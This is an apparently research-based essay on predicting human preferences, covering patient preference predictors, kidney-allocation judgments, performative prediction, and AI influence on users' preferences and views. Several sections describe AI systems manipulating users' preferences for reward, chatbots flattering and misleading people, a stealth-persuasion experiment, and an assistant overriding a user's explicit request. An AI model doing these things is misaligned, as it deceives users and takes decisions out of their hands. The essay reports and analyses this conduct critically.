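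### What an assumed bias buys, and what it costs

One approach is to assume that people make particular kinds of mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict the smoking accurately and still be wrong about what this person values. The paper's own model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience in which people give too much weight to whatever is immediate.

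In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, a person values a reward d days away at its amount divided by 1 + d. Someone choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow values them at $100 and $55, so she takes the $100. If the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, she values them at about $3.20 and $3.40, so she plans to wait for the $110, but when day 30 comes she faces the first choice again and takes the $100.

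To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues define many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and tendency to act at random. They then calculate how likely each one would be to behave as observed. In one simulated example, a diner eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A model that leaves out impatience infers that the diner prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe, because someone who prefers the cafe may still give in to the donuts when they are close.

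False beliefs add more possible explanations for a person's behavior. A diner who takes a long route to the cafe may be avoiding the donut shop, or may have been heading for a noodle shop they didn't know was closed.

The researchers also showed 120 people earlier trips suggesting that the diner liked the cafe, then asked them to explain such routes. People gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the model's assumptions resemble the ones people ordinarily make. It can't show that either set of assumptions is correct about what the diner wants on reflection, because the diner is a figure on a grid and has no real preferences to check them against.

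The answer also depends on what the researchers assume before they see any behavior. The 0.59 rises if they assume diners rarely act at random. More importantly, the model treats the preference a person has from a distance as what she wants, and the pull of a nearby donut as an error. Someone else might think the diner loves donuts and visits the cafe out of guilt. Data can show that a person's choice reverses as the reward gets closer, and can favor one formula for impatience over another, but can't show which of the two choices was the mistake.

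When a student asks to withdraw from every surgical program after a humiliating night shift, a system built on this assumption would treat her request as a passing impulse, even if she had learned something true about surgery during the shift. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

### Answering the same moral question again

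Researchers don't have the true answer to compare predictions with, so they need a substitute. One candidate is the answer a person keeps giving on different days. Someone who always gives the same answer may have a considered view, though a changed answer may mean that she has reconsidered.

Keswani and colleagues tried to separate moral change from noise in this way when they studied judgments about who should receive a kidney. In each of up to five sessions, participants judged 60 pairs of hypothetical patients. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, drinking habits and past violent crimes.

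The researchers counted changed answers to the repeated pairs. They also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact. Someone who wavers over a close case while their weights stay the same is probably just unsure, whereas someone who starts giving much more weight to dependents may have changed a principle. The researchers divided people at the midpoint on each measure, which produced four groups.

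| | Weights steadier between sessions | Weights less steady |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers steadier** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Answers less steady** | 55 people | 153 people |

People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they really cared about, in which case an AI should learn from their latest answers. Or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their earliest answers are better. The choices fit both explanations. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers would need to ask people for their reasons, because even repeated choices don't show why an individual changed.

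People who spent more time on the repeated pairs were slightly more likely to change their answers, even after the researchers accounted for how hard each person found the pair. This is a problem for treating slower answers as more reflective.

Unsteady people were also harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were less steady on both measures than for people who were steadier on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group. For the unsteady group, the individual models also tended to get worse the older their training data was.

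Some of those errors are unavoidable, because no model can predict a person's random departures from her usual answer. A model might therefore score badly even if it captures her considered view perfectly. It might also score very well on someone who has been repeating a prejudice for years.

In a related study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a small neural network trained on only 20 of a person's choices between kidney patients predicted that person's other choices with 82% accuracy. Language models shown the same 20 choices as examples barely improved. Like the longer study, this one measures how well a model predicts what people say about hypothetical patients, but not what they would say after learning more about transplants. The longer study repeated its questions over two weeks without giving participants any new information about transplants.

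### Answers after deliberation

Another approach is to ask people again after they have reflected. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts, and then take the same survey again. Their second answers should be closer than their first to what they would think if they were well informed.

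Researchers could give a model each participant's first answers and the briefing papers, and ask it to predict that person's second answers. The model would have to beat a forecast that nobody changes their answers, and predict which people do. A comparison group that took both surveys without deliberating would show how much of the change was noise.

Even a perfect score would show only that the model could predict the result of that particular deliberation. Different briefing papers or companions might have led the same people to different conclusions. Ideal-adviser theories face the same difficulty with the order in which an adviser learns things. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of decision theory. Participants disagreed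 about which choices were rational. When the researchers argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds.

People who change their answer after hearing an argument may have understood the problem better, or they may have given in to a persuasive psychologist. Calling the second answer the reflective one assumes that the argument improved their judgment. That is also a normative assumption, but people can at least inspect this one by reading the briefing papers and deciding whether they were fair. Researchers could also randomly assign people to different deliberations. If people who started with the same views reached much the same conclusion in every deliberation, it would be more reasonable to treat that conclusion as their reflective preference.

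### Predicting what a patient would choose

Medicine has the most developed attempts to check such predictions, because hospitals can't avoid predicting what patients would want. When a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions, doctors often ask relatives to decide as the patient would have, a standard known as substituted judgment. The usual estimate is that relatives get this right about 68% of the time. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that relatives misjudge the patient's preferences in between a third and a half of cases.

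Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, an algorithm that would use surveys to estimate what someone of the patient's age, sex and background would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working prototype based on machine learning. The prototype used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland from a survey of older Europeans, including whether they would want doctors to try to resuscitate them if their heart or breathing stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three versions predicted people's answers better than their partners did.

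The prototype is only about five percentage points more accurate than guessing that everyone wants resuscitation. That guess would be right about 65% of the time, based on a slightly different sample from the same Swiss survey in which 65.2% of people wanted resuscitation. The prototype is still more accurate than people's partners, which is useful to a hospital because it would otherwise ask the partner.

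Language models have reached similar figures. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, OpenAI's GPT-4 used some of a person's choices between treatments to predict others with about 70% accuracy. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then leveled off. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

All of these scores measure how well a predictor matches the hypothetical choices of people who can still decide for themselves. Those choices can differ from what a patient would want on reflection.

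Whether people say they want resuscitation depends heavily on the state of health the question describes. The Swiss survey didn't specify one, and most respondents were in good health. According to *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, most other surveys ask about resuscitation for someone with a particular condition, such as terminal cancer or advanced dementia, and people then largely refuse it. A model could predict a woman's survey answer correctly and still be wrong about what she would want once she had dementia.

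People also answer without knowing the facts. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* analyzed the answers of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over. Only 9.3% knew that a 70-year-old who is resuscitated outside a hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjusting for social, regional and health differences.

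This is the identification problem in a hospital setting. A man who says yes may want to live however poor the odds, or he may overestimate them. His answer is the same either way, and a predictor trained on such answers will reproduce the mistake along with the preference. But this mistake is much easier to investigate than general irrationality. Researchers could tell people the survival rate, ask them again, and train a predictor on the second answers. They shouldn't assume that everyone would answer like the 9.3%, who may have known the odds because they had watched a relative die or worked in a hospital, which could also have affected their answers.

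Optimism about survival makes people more likely to want resuscitation, but correcting for it could leave other mistakes. Healthy people also tend to expect life with an illness to be worse than patients report, which could lead them to refuse treatment they would later be glad of. The two errors might partly cancel out for one person and not for another, so a model can't recover informed preferences just by lowering its estimate of how much everyone wants resuscitation.

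Patients change their minds too. Prince and colleagues cite research finding that only 70% of end-of-life care preferences were stable over time among patients with advance directives, which are written instructions for future care. Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no answer with 70.6% accuracy, 30% of people later switch, and the model's errors are unrelated to who switches. Its prediction would match the later answer about 58% of the time (0.706 × 0.7 + 0.294 × 0.3). Doctors want to know what the patient wanted when last able to decide, so the age of the data matters. As with the kidney choices, some of the switching may be noise, and some may happen because patients have come to understand their illness.

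Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* why no later event settles what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. There may be no record of the patient's wishes, and the patient can't confirm a prediction while unable to decide. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask afterwards. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want, so their approval then doesn't show what they would have said before.

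They suggest a test closer to the real situation. Researchers could study people who are likely to lose the ability to decide, predict their preferences from older data, and compare the predictions with what these people say shortly before they lose that ability and after any recovery. The test would use the views of people facing an illness instead of healthy people's guesses about a distant one. It still wouldn't show what people would want while unconscious, or after more thought than they had time for.

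Earp and colleagues reply that relatives face the same problem, so the fair question is whether a predictor does better than they do. That is a good reason not to demand certainty from a machine. But the comparison judges both against the patient's answers to hypothetical questions, and a predictor that matches those answers more closely than a relative does could also be copying more of the patient's misunderstandings. A daughter who knows that her father has badly misjudged his chances might be marked wrong for giving the answer he would give if he understood them.

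### The dispute over personal predictors

Critics of the first proposals objected that surveys of other people are the wrong kind of evidence about a patient, because respecting a person means relying on that person's own values. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and interviews. Earp and colleagues haven't yet completed and tested one. Two critics of the idea, Starke and Jox, helped develop the Swiss prototype, which uses other methods.

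In their 2026 defense, Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor doesn't need to understand a patient's reasons in order to be useful, and that it could offer reasons for people to check. In an example they quote, it might point out that a man named John had emailed a friend in 1990, after the friend's father had a stroke. John had written that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. They would have doctors and relatives weigh the prediction with everything else they know. (One of them, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, also worked on the kidney study, where he disclosed that he owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.)

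John's email could equally support the opposite conclusion. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that when someone has left a relevant statement, doctors and relatives should read it themselves. Training a model on John's email discards when he wrote it, to whom, and whether he was joking. When there is no relevant statement, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population. It might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. This would repeat the survey approach in the patient's own writing style, which could make a distressed family trust it too much.

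Marchegiani would instead use AI to search a patient's messages and show the family relevant passages word for word, with their dates and context, sorted into those for and against a treatment. The family and doctors would then decide. The family can check a quotation against the original, but no one can reliably trace a trained model's answer to its sources. This approach seems clearly better for a case like John's.

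The argument is less convincing when the evidence is spread across many messages. A woman may never have mentioned resuscitation but have written a hundred messages about hating hospitals, nursing her mother and wanting to see her grandchildren grow up. Together, these messages might settle the question even if no single one does. The kidney network shows that this can work in principle, since it had learned only from one person, and none of that person's 20 choices gave the answer to the next pair. Marchegiani can fairly reply that the new pairs were very similar to the old ones, whereas a decision about life support is not very similar to the subjects of the woman's messages. A search might also miss the relevant messages. In HorizonBench, searches based on similarity often missed the evidence that mattered because it came up in a conversation about something else.

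Marchegiani also questions the evidence that language models could do this. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted people's attitudes well from interviews with them. Marchegiani points out that the researchers put each interview directly into the model's instructions, where many years of someone's emails might not fit. This objection applies to a particular design, and it will matter less if models can read longer records. It means that the study's accuracy shouldn't be used as an estimate of a personal predictor's accuracy, though it doesn't show that such a predictor would fail.

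The objection from autonomy would remain even if predictions were highly accurate. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 papers and found more arguments against these systems than for them. One is that statistical prediction doesn't account for people's capacity to form, revise and justify their preferences by reasoning. Another is that patients care about how others make the decision as well as the result. A man might want his daughter to decide even though he knows an algorithm would guess his wishes more accurately.

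The first argument counts against treating a prediction as the patient's decision, just as predicted consent isn't consent. It counts less against using a prediction as evidence, because an unconscious patient can't reason about the treatment, and relatives have to guess as well. The second argument suggests asking people in advance who or what should decide for them. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey that asked 1,169 people whether they would want a predictor to be part of the decision if a car accident left them unable to make it. About 79% said yes and 15% said no. This supports using a predictor for people who have agreed to it, but doesn't justify using one for people who said no, however accurate it might be.

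Ballantyne and Style suggest that a system draft an advance directive while the person can still decide, so that she can correct it before anyone relies on it. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion, which would make predictions easier to check. The draft could state the real chance of surviving resuscitation and ask about dementia and cancer separately, so that she judged each prediction with better information than the Swiss respondents had. Her corrections would also show how often the system was wrong. But her approval would be a reliable test of the predictions only if reading the draft hadn't changed what she wanted.

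## Whether a system that predicts preferences also shapes them

A draft directive can change what its reader wants, and so can any other prediction once a system acts on it. If a music service predicts that a listener will like country music, it plays her more country songs. She gets to know them, grows fond of them and plays them herself, so the prediction comes true. The service's measured accuracy rises, but the measurement doesn't show how much of the rise comes from knowing her taste and how much from changing it.

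### Forecasts that come true because a system acts on them

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a bank thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes, people often predict an illness in order to prevent it, and if they succeed, the prediction will look wrong.

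Developers normally look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population's behavior depend on the model. If D(m) is how people behave once model m is in use, then

performative risk of m = average error of m on D(m).

Developers often deal with changes in people's behavior by retraining a model on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on one model if the error measure meets certain conditions and behavior isn't too sensitive to changes in the model. They call this model stable because no other model would better predict the behavior it produces. But a different model might have a smaller error by making people behave more predictably.

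An example adapted from their paper shows how. Suppose a woman watches one film every evening, either a thriller or a documentary, and would choose the thriller 60% of the time if left alone. A streaming app forecasts the chance that she will choose a thriller and arranges her home page to match. For every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the arrangement raises her actual chance of choosing a thriller by 3 points:

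actual chance = 60% + 0.3 × (forecast − 50%).

| What the app does | Forecast | Evenings with a thriller | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts without acting | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Acts on that forecast | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Retrains until forecast and behavior match | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Uses the forecast with the smallest error | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

In the last row, the forecast is 7.5 points too high, yet its error is the smallest because the woman has become easier to predict. If the app guessed "thriller" every evening, it would be right 67.5% of the time instead of 60%, because she now watches fewer documentaries, even though the app has learned nothing new about her. If the influence were 3.8 points instead of 3, the forecast with the smallest error would be 92%, and she would watch thrillers on 76% of evenings.

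Retraining doesn't reliably prevent bad results. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model arrive at the model with the largest performative risk.

The developers could detect some of this influence by having the home page ignore the forecast on randomly chosen evenings. If the woman's taste hadn't changed, she would watch thrillers on 60% of those evenings, and a forecast of 75% would be too high. But if months of thrillers had dulled her interest in documentaries, her changed taste would affect those evenings too, and the test could miss the change. To detect a lasting change, the developers would have to compare people randomly assigned to use the app with people randomly assigned not to.

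### When the person doing the judging can change

The app in this example aims only for accuracy. An assistant that aims to satisfy its user has a more direct reason to change what she wants, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

Researchers usually describe such a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, which affects the next state and earns a reward, a number representing how good the result is. The system learns to maximize its total reward, and the rule that assigns rewards never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she would rate the system's actions. The system's action, a, can now change both the world, s, and the person:

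(s, θ) and a → (next s, next θ), with reward R_θ(s, a, next s).

The reward function R depends on θ, the person's state of mind, because the same person can rate the same action differently in different states of mind. Sometimes no way of behaving is best under every θ the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous, and someone then has to choose which θ to judge by.

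Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, is in this situation. Suppose that she starts out health-conscious and that the assistant has four months. If it encourages her to eat well, she stays health-conscious. If it soothes her worries, she becomes carefree from the second month on. Health-conscious Alice rates each month of encouragement at 2 and each month of soothing at −6, while carefree Alice rates them at −2 and 6. Both would rate a month without the assistant at 0, and without it she would stay health-conscious. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

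| Whose ratings count | Encourage | Soothe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice as she is in each month | 8 | 12 | Soothe |
| Alice as she is at the end | 8 | 24 | Soothe |
| Alice as she was at the start | 8 | −24 | Encourage |
| Every Alice, each with a veto | 8 and −8 | −24 and 24 | Do nothing |

Under the first rule, soothing loses 6 points in the first month, when Alice still objects, and gains 18 over the next three. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn by reinforcement implicitly follow this rule, because they add up clicks or other engagement as it happens. Which option scores higher depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over two months, encouragement would win by 4 points to 0, and over three months the two would tie. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which only one change of preferences is possible and it can't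 be reversed. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average rating afterward would be sufficiently higher than the best average without it.

The second rule resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Asking people afterward helps because they often understand their choices better by then, but the system has also already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people and sometimes mislead them.

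Other developers first build a model of a user's preferences and then train the system to satisfy that fixed model. This can amount to serving the initial self, which can discourage Alice from changing, even though it seems safest because she gets what she asked for. If she had been carefree when the assistant learned her preferences, it would have kept soothing her, and if she had later begun to worry about her health, it would have had a reason to talk her out of worrying. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that encourages a user's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them at the start, although he would otherwise have come to question them.

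Serving a person's initial preferences can even push the person away from them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant loyal to his early ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and then keep him in that life against his later wishes.

The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits only behavior that every reachable version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system. From the permitted options, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. The assistant could teach Alice to cook, for example, if both versions of her would be glad to learn. But the rule would forbid the encouragement that the real Alice requested if the carefree Alice, who might never exist, would rate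 it below having no system. Kanwal and Tran object that following the rule would often mean doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very cautious, and suggest that if nothing passes the test, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

Under another of their eight objectives, the system treats one set of preferences as correct throughout. They include coherent extrapolated volition in this category, along with attempts to correct for people's biases. If Alice on reflection prefers health, an assistant with this objective would encourage her, as it should. But someone would still have to decide which preferences are correct. Derek's case also shows that a system can satisfy a chosen set of preferences by leading the person away from them.

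More mathematics wouldn't settle the choice, because the same numbers can describe both influence that seems wrong and influence that seems right. Suppose Alice had been worried about leaving the house, and soothing had let her go out again. The table could be the same, but most people would now want the assistant to soothe her. The framework also can't directly represent her original request. She wanted help remaining a certain kind of person, but the ratings apply to actions and their results, not to changes from one θ to another.

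### What recommendations change

These examples show only that a system could have an incentive to influence people. The clearest evidence that recommendations do influence them comes from an experiment on the film site MovieLens, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022). For each of 1,006 members, the researchers randomly divided the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. The researchers asked members about films from the second group without recommending them, and did neither with the third. The three groups had similar predicted ratings, so differences in what members watched over the following months must have come from the treatment or from chance.

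Members watched about 1.2% of the films in the untouched group. Asking members about a film raised that share by only about 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the share to roughly 3%, so drawing attention to a film explains little of the effect. Recommending a film also raised the chance that members opened its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%.

The effect on members' expectations was much smaller. The researchers asked members before and after the site recommended a film how they would rate it. On average, recommendations did not move these expectations measurably closer to the site's predicted rating. They did so only when members had been unsure, and by an estimated twentieth of a star or so for the most unsure members. This may understate the effect, because the comparison excluded members who became keen enough to watch the film.

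The experiment doesn't show that anyone's taste changed. A member who learns that a film would suit her and then watches it may be satisfying a taste she already had. MovieLens also doesn't sell films, so it has no sales to gain by changing her taste. But she can rate only films she has watched, so recommendations affect the data the site uses to predict her preferences.

### What conversations change

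Language models can influence people more directly by talking with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers had models try to change UK adults' views on political issues in conversations of two to ten turns. A month after people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36–42% of the immediate effect remained.

Most assistants don't openly argue for a position, so a field experiment on hidden persuasion is more relevant to everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some people kept the same chatbot, while others got a version instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. At the end, some of those who had used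 the ordinary chatbot had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Someone in the middle of a bell-shaped range of opinion would move past about 1% of other people in the first case and about 14% in the second. The researchers had chosen basic income because they expected views on it to be easy to change, so the small effect of hidden persuasion is reassuring. But the chatbot was following instructions, and a system that learned by trial and error which remarks changed its users might be more effective.

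A model can also change people's views without being instructed to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people held spoken conversations with language models, and their opinions shifted even when the model had no position to defend. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because in a control group that had no conversation, the first and second measurements of opinion correlated at 0.94.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found a similar effect on values. They asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, some participants first spent up to ten minutes discussing it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and others read a fixed text based on the same models' output. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. Even so, participants who talked with a chatbot gave more weight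 to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones than those who read the text did. The difference was 0.37–0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, but had almost disappeared by the next dilemma.

A temporary shift can have lasting effects if it comes at the wrong moment. Suppose the medical student discusses her ranking with a chatbot on the evening she has to submit it. Her values may return to normal by the weekend, but she will have committed to years at a hospital. The ranking would also mislead anyone who treated it as a record of her settled preferences.

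Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose one in the future, whether or not they had wanted it at first. However, people rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

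This resembles the music service's feedback loop. If a company predicted that its users would come to prefer talking to an AI, and so offered them one whenever they were upset, the offer would help make the prediction true. That wouldn't necessarily be manipulation, because some people may have discovered that the AI was more helpful than they expected. The shift is more worrying if it leads people to neglect friends they would later want, and a month is too short to find out whether it does.

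### Holding the system to what would have happened anyway

One way to limit a system's influence is to use how the person would have developed without it as a baseline. Carroll and colleagues examine two versions. The first judges the assistant's behavior each month by the preferences Alice would have had that month without it. The second lets the assistant satisfy her current preferences, but forbids any behavior that would make them develop differently than they would have without it.

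Both work well for Alice as long as she would have stayed health-conscious. But suppose she would have become carefree in the second month anyway, which may be what she feared when she asked for help. Under the first version, four months of encouragement would then score 2 − 6 = −4 and soothing would score −6 + 18 = 12, so the assistant would soothe her. The second would rule out encouragement because encouragement would keep her health-conscious. Either way, she couldn't get the help she asked for. A tutor or a therapist would have the same problem, since people go to them to change.

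Someone also has to estimate how the person would have developed without the system. The consumer-confidence study found that predictions of how individuals would change were only slightly better than chance, so an estimate for Alice alone would be very rough. Researchers can estimate the average effect on many people by randomly withholding the system from some of them, but they must still decide what those people should do instead. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots influence people's views, the control group chatted with a model about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned people's dealings with chatbots, so merely using one might have taught participants something relevant. A comparison with people who used no chatbot would have included any such effect.

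Another approach is to stop the system from planning ahead, which removes the incentive to change someone for a later reward. With a horizon of one month, Alice's assistant would encourage her. But some influence works immediately. Clickbait gets a click today even if it loses trust later, so optimizing only for today's clicks favors it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Longer horizons restore the incentive for slow manipulation, though, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to prevent both.

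### Judging how the change came about

All of these rules compare preferences before and after, or with and without the system. But Alice might become carefree because her medical tests came back clear, or because an assistant that had learned that reassurance gets good ratings reassured her. Her preferences could end up the same in both cases, and most people would object only to the second.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a reason to consider how a preference changed. They argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons for acting, so looking only at a preference misses much of what matters about it. They propose that everyone affected by an assistant should negotiate and agree on the standards it must meet. Those standards could allow it to show Alice her test results or argue with her openly, but forbid it to flatter her or hide what it is trying to do. They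 could also allow the kind of influence that the tutor and the therapist have.

A standard for the process is easiest to apply to obvious cases. The chatbots in the study by Rahman and colleagues had instructions that most people would consider fair for a discussion, and they still shifted people's values. Participants' impressions of the chatbots didn't predict whose values would move, so asking users whether a conversation seemed fair may not reveal the influence. A model can also mislead by choosing which true things to mention. If it spends most of a conversation on the student's career and one sentence on her partner, every sentence may be accurate but the overall emphasis still unfair. Judging that requires a view of how much attention each consideration deserves.

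### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran combine limits on the result with limits on the process. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their system would try to improve a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- It should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
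- She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- Its influence on her preferences should stay within set limits.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The limit on influence is the most precise. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences she would be expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. The system must satisfy

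Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step,

where B is a total budget for influence and δ is a limit for each step.

As written, these formulas don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. Suppose an app raises someone's liking for thrillers by 4 points in the first month and never changes it again. After a year it will have used up 48 points of its budget, because the sum counts the same shift every month. The second limit is meant to control how fast preferences change, but it caps how far they can be from the baseline, so it would forbid a large change even over ten years. The formulas also compare expected preferences, which are averages over possible outcomes. If a system were equally likely to make someone much more trusting or much less trusting, the two possibilities would cancel out and its measured influence could be zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes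 would fix this last problem, and measuring the change from one step to the next would help with the other two.

The constraints also depend on one another. Carefree Alice would look back on four months of soothing and endorse it, so the second constraint wouldn't protect her. The fourth would help if the assistant had told her that fast food was harmless, but not if it had soothed her with carefully chosen truths. The limit on influence might then be the only constraint that could stop the assistant, and it would work only with a sensible baseline and budget. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to choose both, and how to measure preferences a system can't observe directly. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention suits some people badly, such as someone whose present wants come from an addiction.

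They suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence. An app that recommends a film once a week might then need only an occasional randomized check, while a companion that someone confides in every day would need close monitoring. The study of emotional support gives some reason for this distinction, since the daily conversations that changed people's preferences were the personal ones.

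## How safely an AI could act on predicted preferences

Limiting an assistant's influence on people's preferences doesn't protect them from wrong predictions. An assistant could leave the medical student's preferences unchanged and still ruin her career by acting on a mistaken prediction of what she will want. The harm depends largely on how much weight the assistant gives the prediction, which developers can choose in advance.

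### Five ways to use a forecast

Suppose again that the student has had a humiliating night shift and tells her assistant to withdraw her from every surgical program. The assistant predicts that she will regret it. It could respond in five ways, each giving the prediction more weight than the last.

| Design | What the assistant does | Accuracy it needs | Who notices a mistake, and how they correct it |
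|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the request | Withdraws her at once | None | She does, perhaps too late to reapply |
| Ask about the specific choice | Asks whether she means every program, including the one in Boston | Enough to pick questions worth her time | She does, by answering before anything happens |
| Offer the forecast as advice | Tells her it expects her to regret this, and why, then does what she decides | Honest odds: a stated 70% should come true about 70% of the time | She may, if the reasons don't fit what she knows, and she can ignore them |
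| Act reversibly | Holds the withdrawal until morning, tells her, and lets her send it sooner | High enough to outweigh the cost of undoing mistakes | She does, if she reads the notice, and she can send the withdrawal herself |
| Override the request | Keeps her applications in place whatever she decides | Very high, and checked by someone else | Possibly nobody |

Only an assistant that follows requests as given is unaffected by bad forecasts, because it doesn't use them. An assistant that asks the user uses its forecast only to decide which requests to question, so the forecast can be wrong fairly often without doing much damage. But people get tired of questions. MovieLens members left nearly all of the site's prompts unanswered, and an assistant that questioned every request would probably get no better response.

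Advice can tell the student things she may not know, such as how often people regret withdrawing after a bad shift, but she may trust it too much. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people's donation decisions after they talked to an AI adviser, talked to another person, or got no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. Donations didn't differ between the three conditions. This is some reassurance against undue influence, but it also suggests that good advice might not prevent the student from making a bad decision. Warnings about a person's own regret may have more effect, but the experiment didn't test them.

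Holding the withdrawal overnight is reversible only if she knows about the hold and can end it. Otherwise, the AI is overriding her decision until morning. The hold also isn't reversible in practice if the programs stop accepting changes at midnight, because a withdrawal sent at seven the next morning would have no effect.

An override is the hardest to check because it can prevent anyone from learning that it was wrong. If the assistant keeps her in the running and she becomes a contented surgeon, nobody will find out whether she would have been happier in psychiatry. Her contentment wouldn't prove much, since people often come to accept choices they can't reverse. An override is easier to defend if she asked for it earlier, as Alice did when she banned fast food. Her instruction then authorizes the override, and the assistant uses the forecast only to judge whether the instruction applies.

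### When a forecast is good enough to act on

A simple calculation shows how sure the assistant should be. Let p be the probability that its forecast is right. Compared with following her request, acting on a correct forecast gains B and acting on a wrong one costs C. On average, acting is then worth

p × B − (1 − p) × C,

which is positive only when p is greater than C / (B + C). If B is 1 and C is 4, the assistant should act only when it is more than 80% sure. The numbers are illustrative, but C will usually be larger than B when someone has made an explicit request, because a mistaken override gives her the wrong result and also takes the decision away from her.

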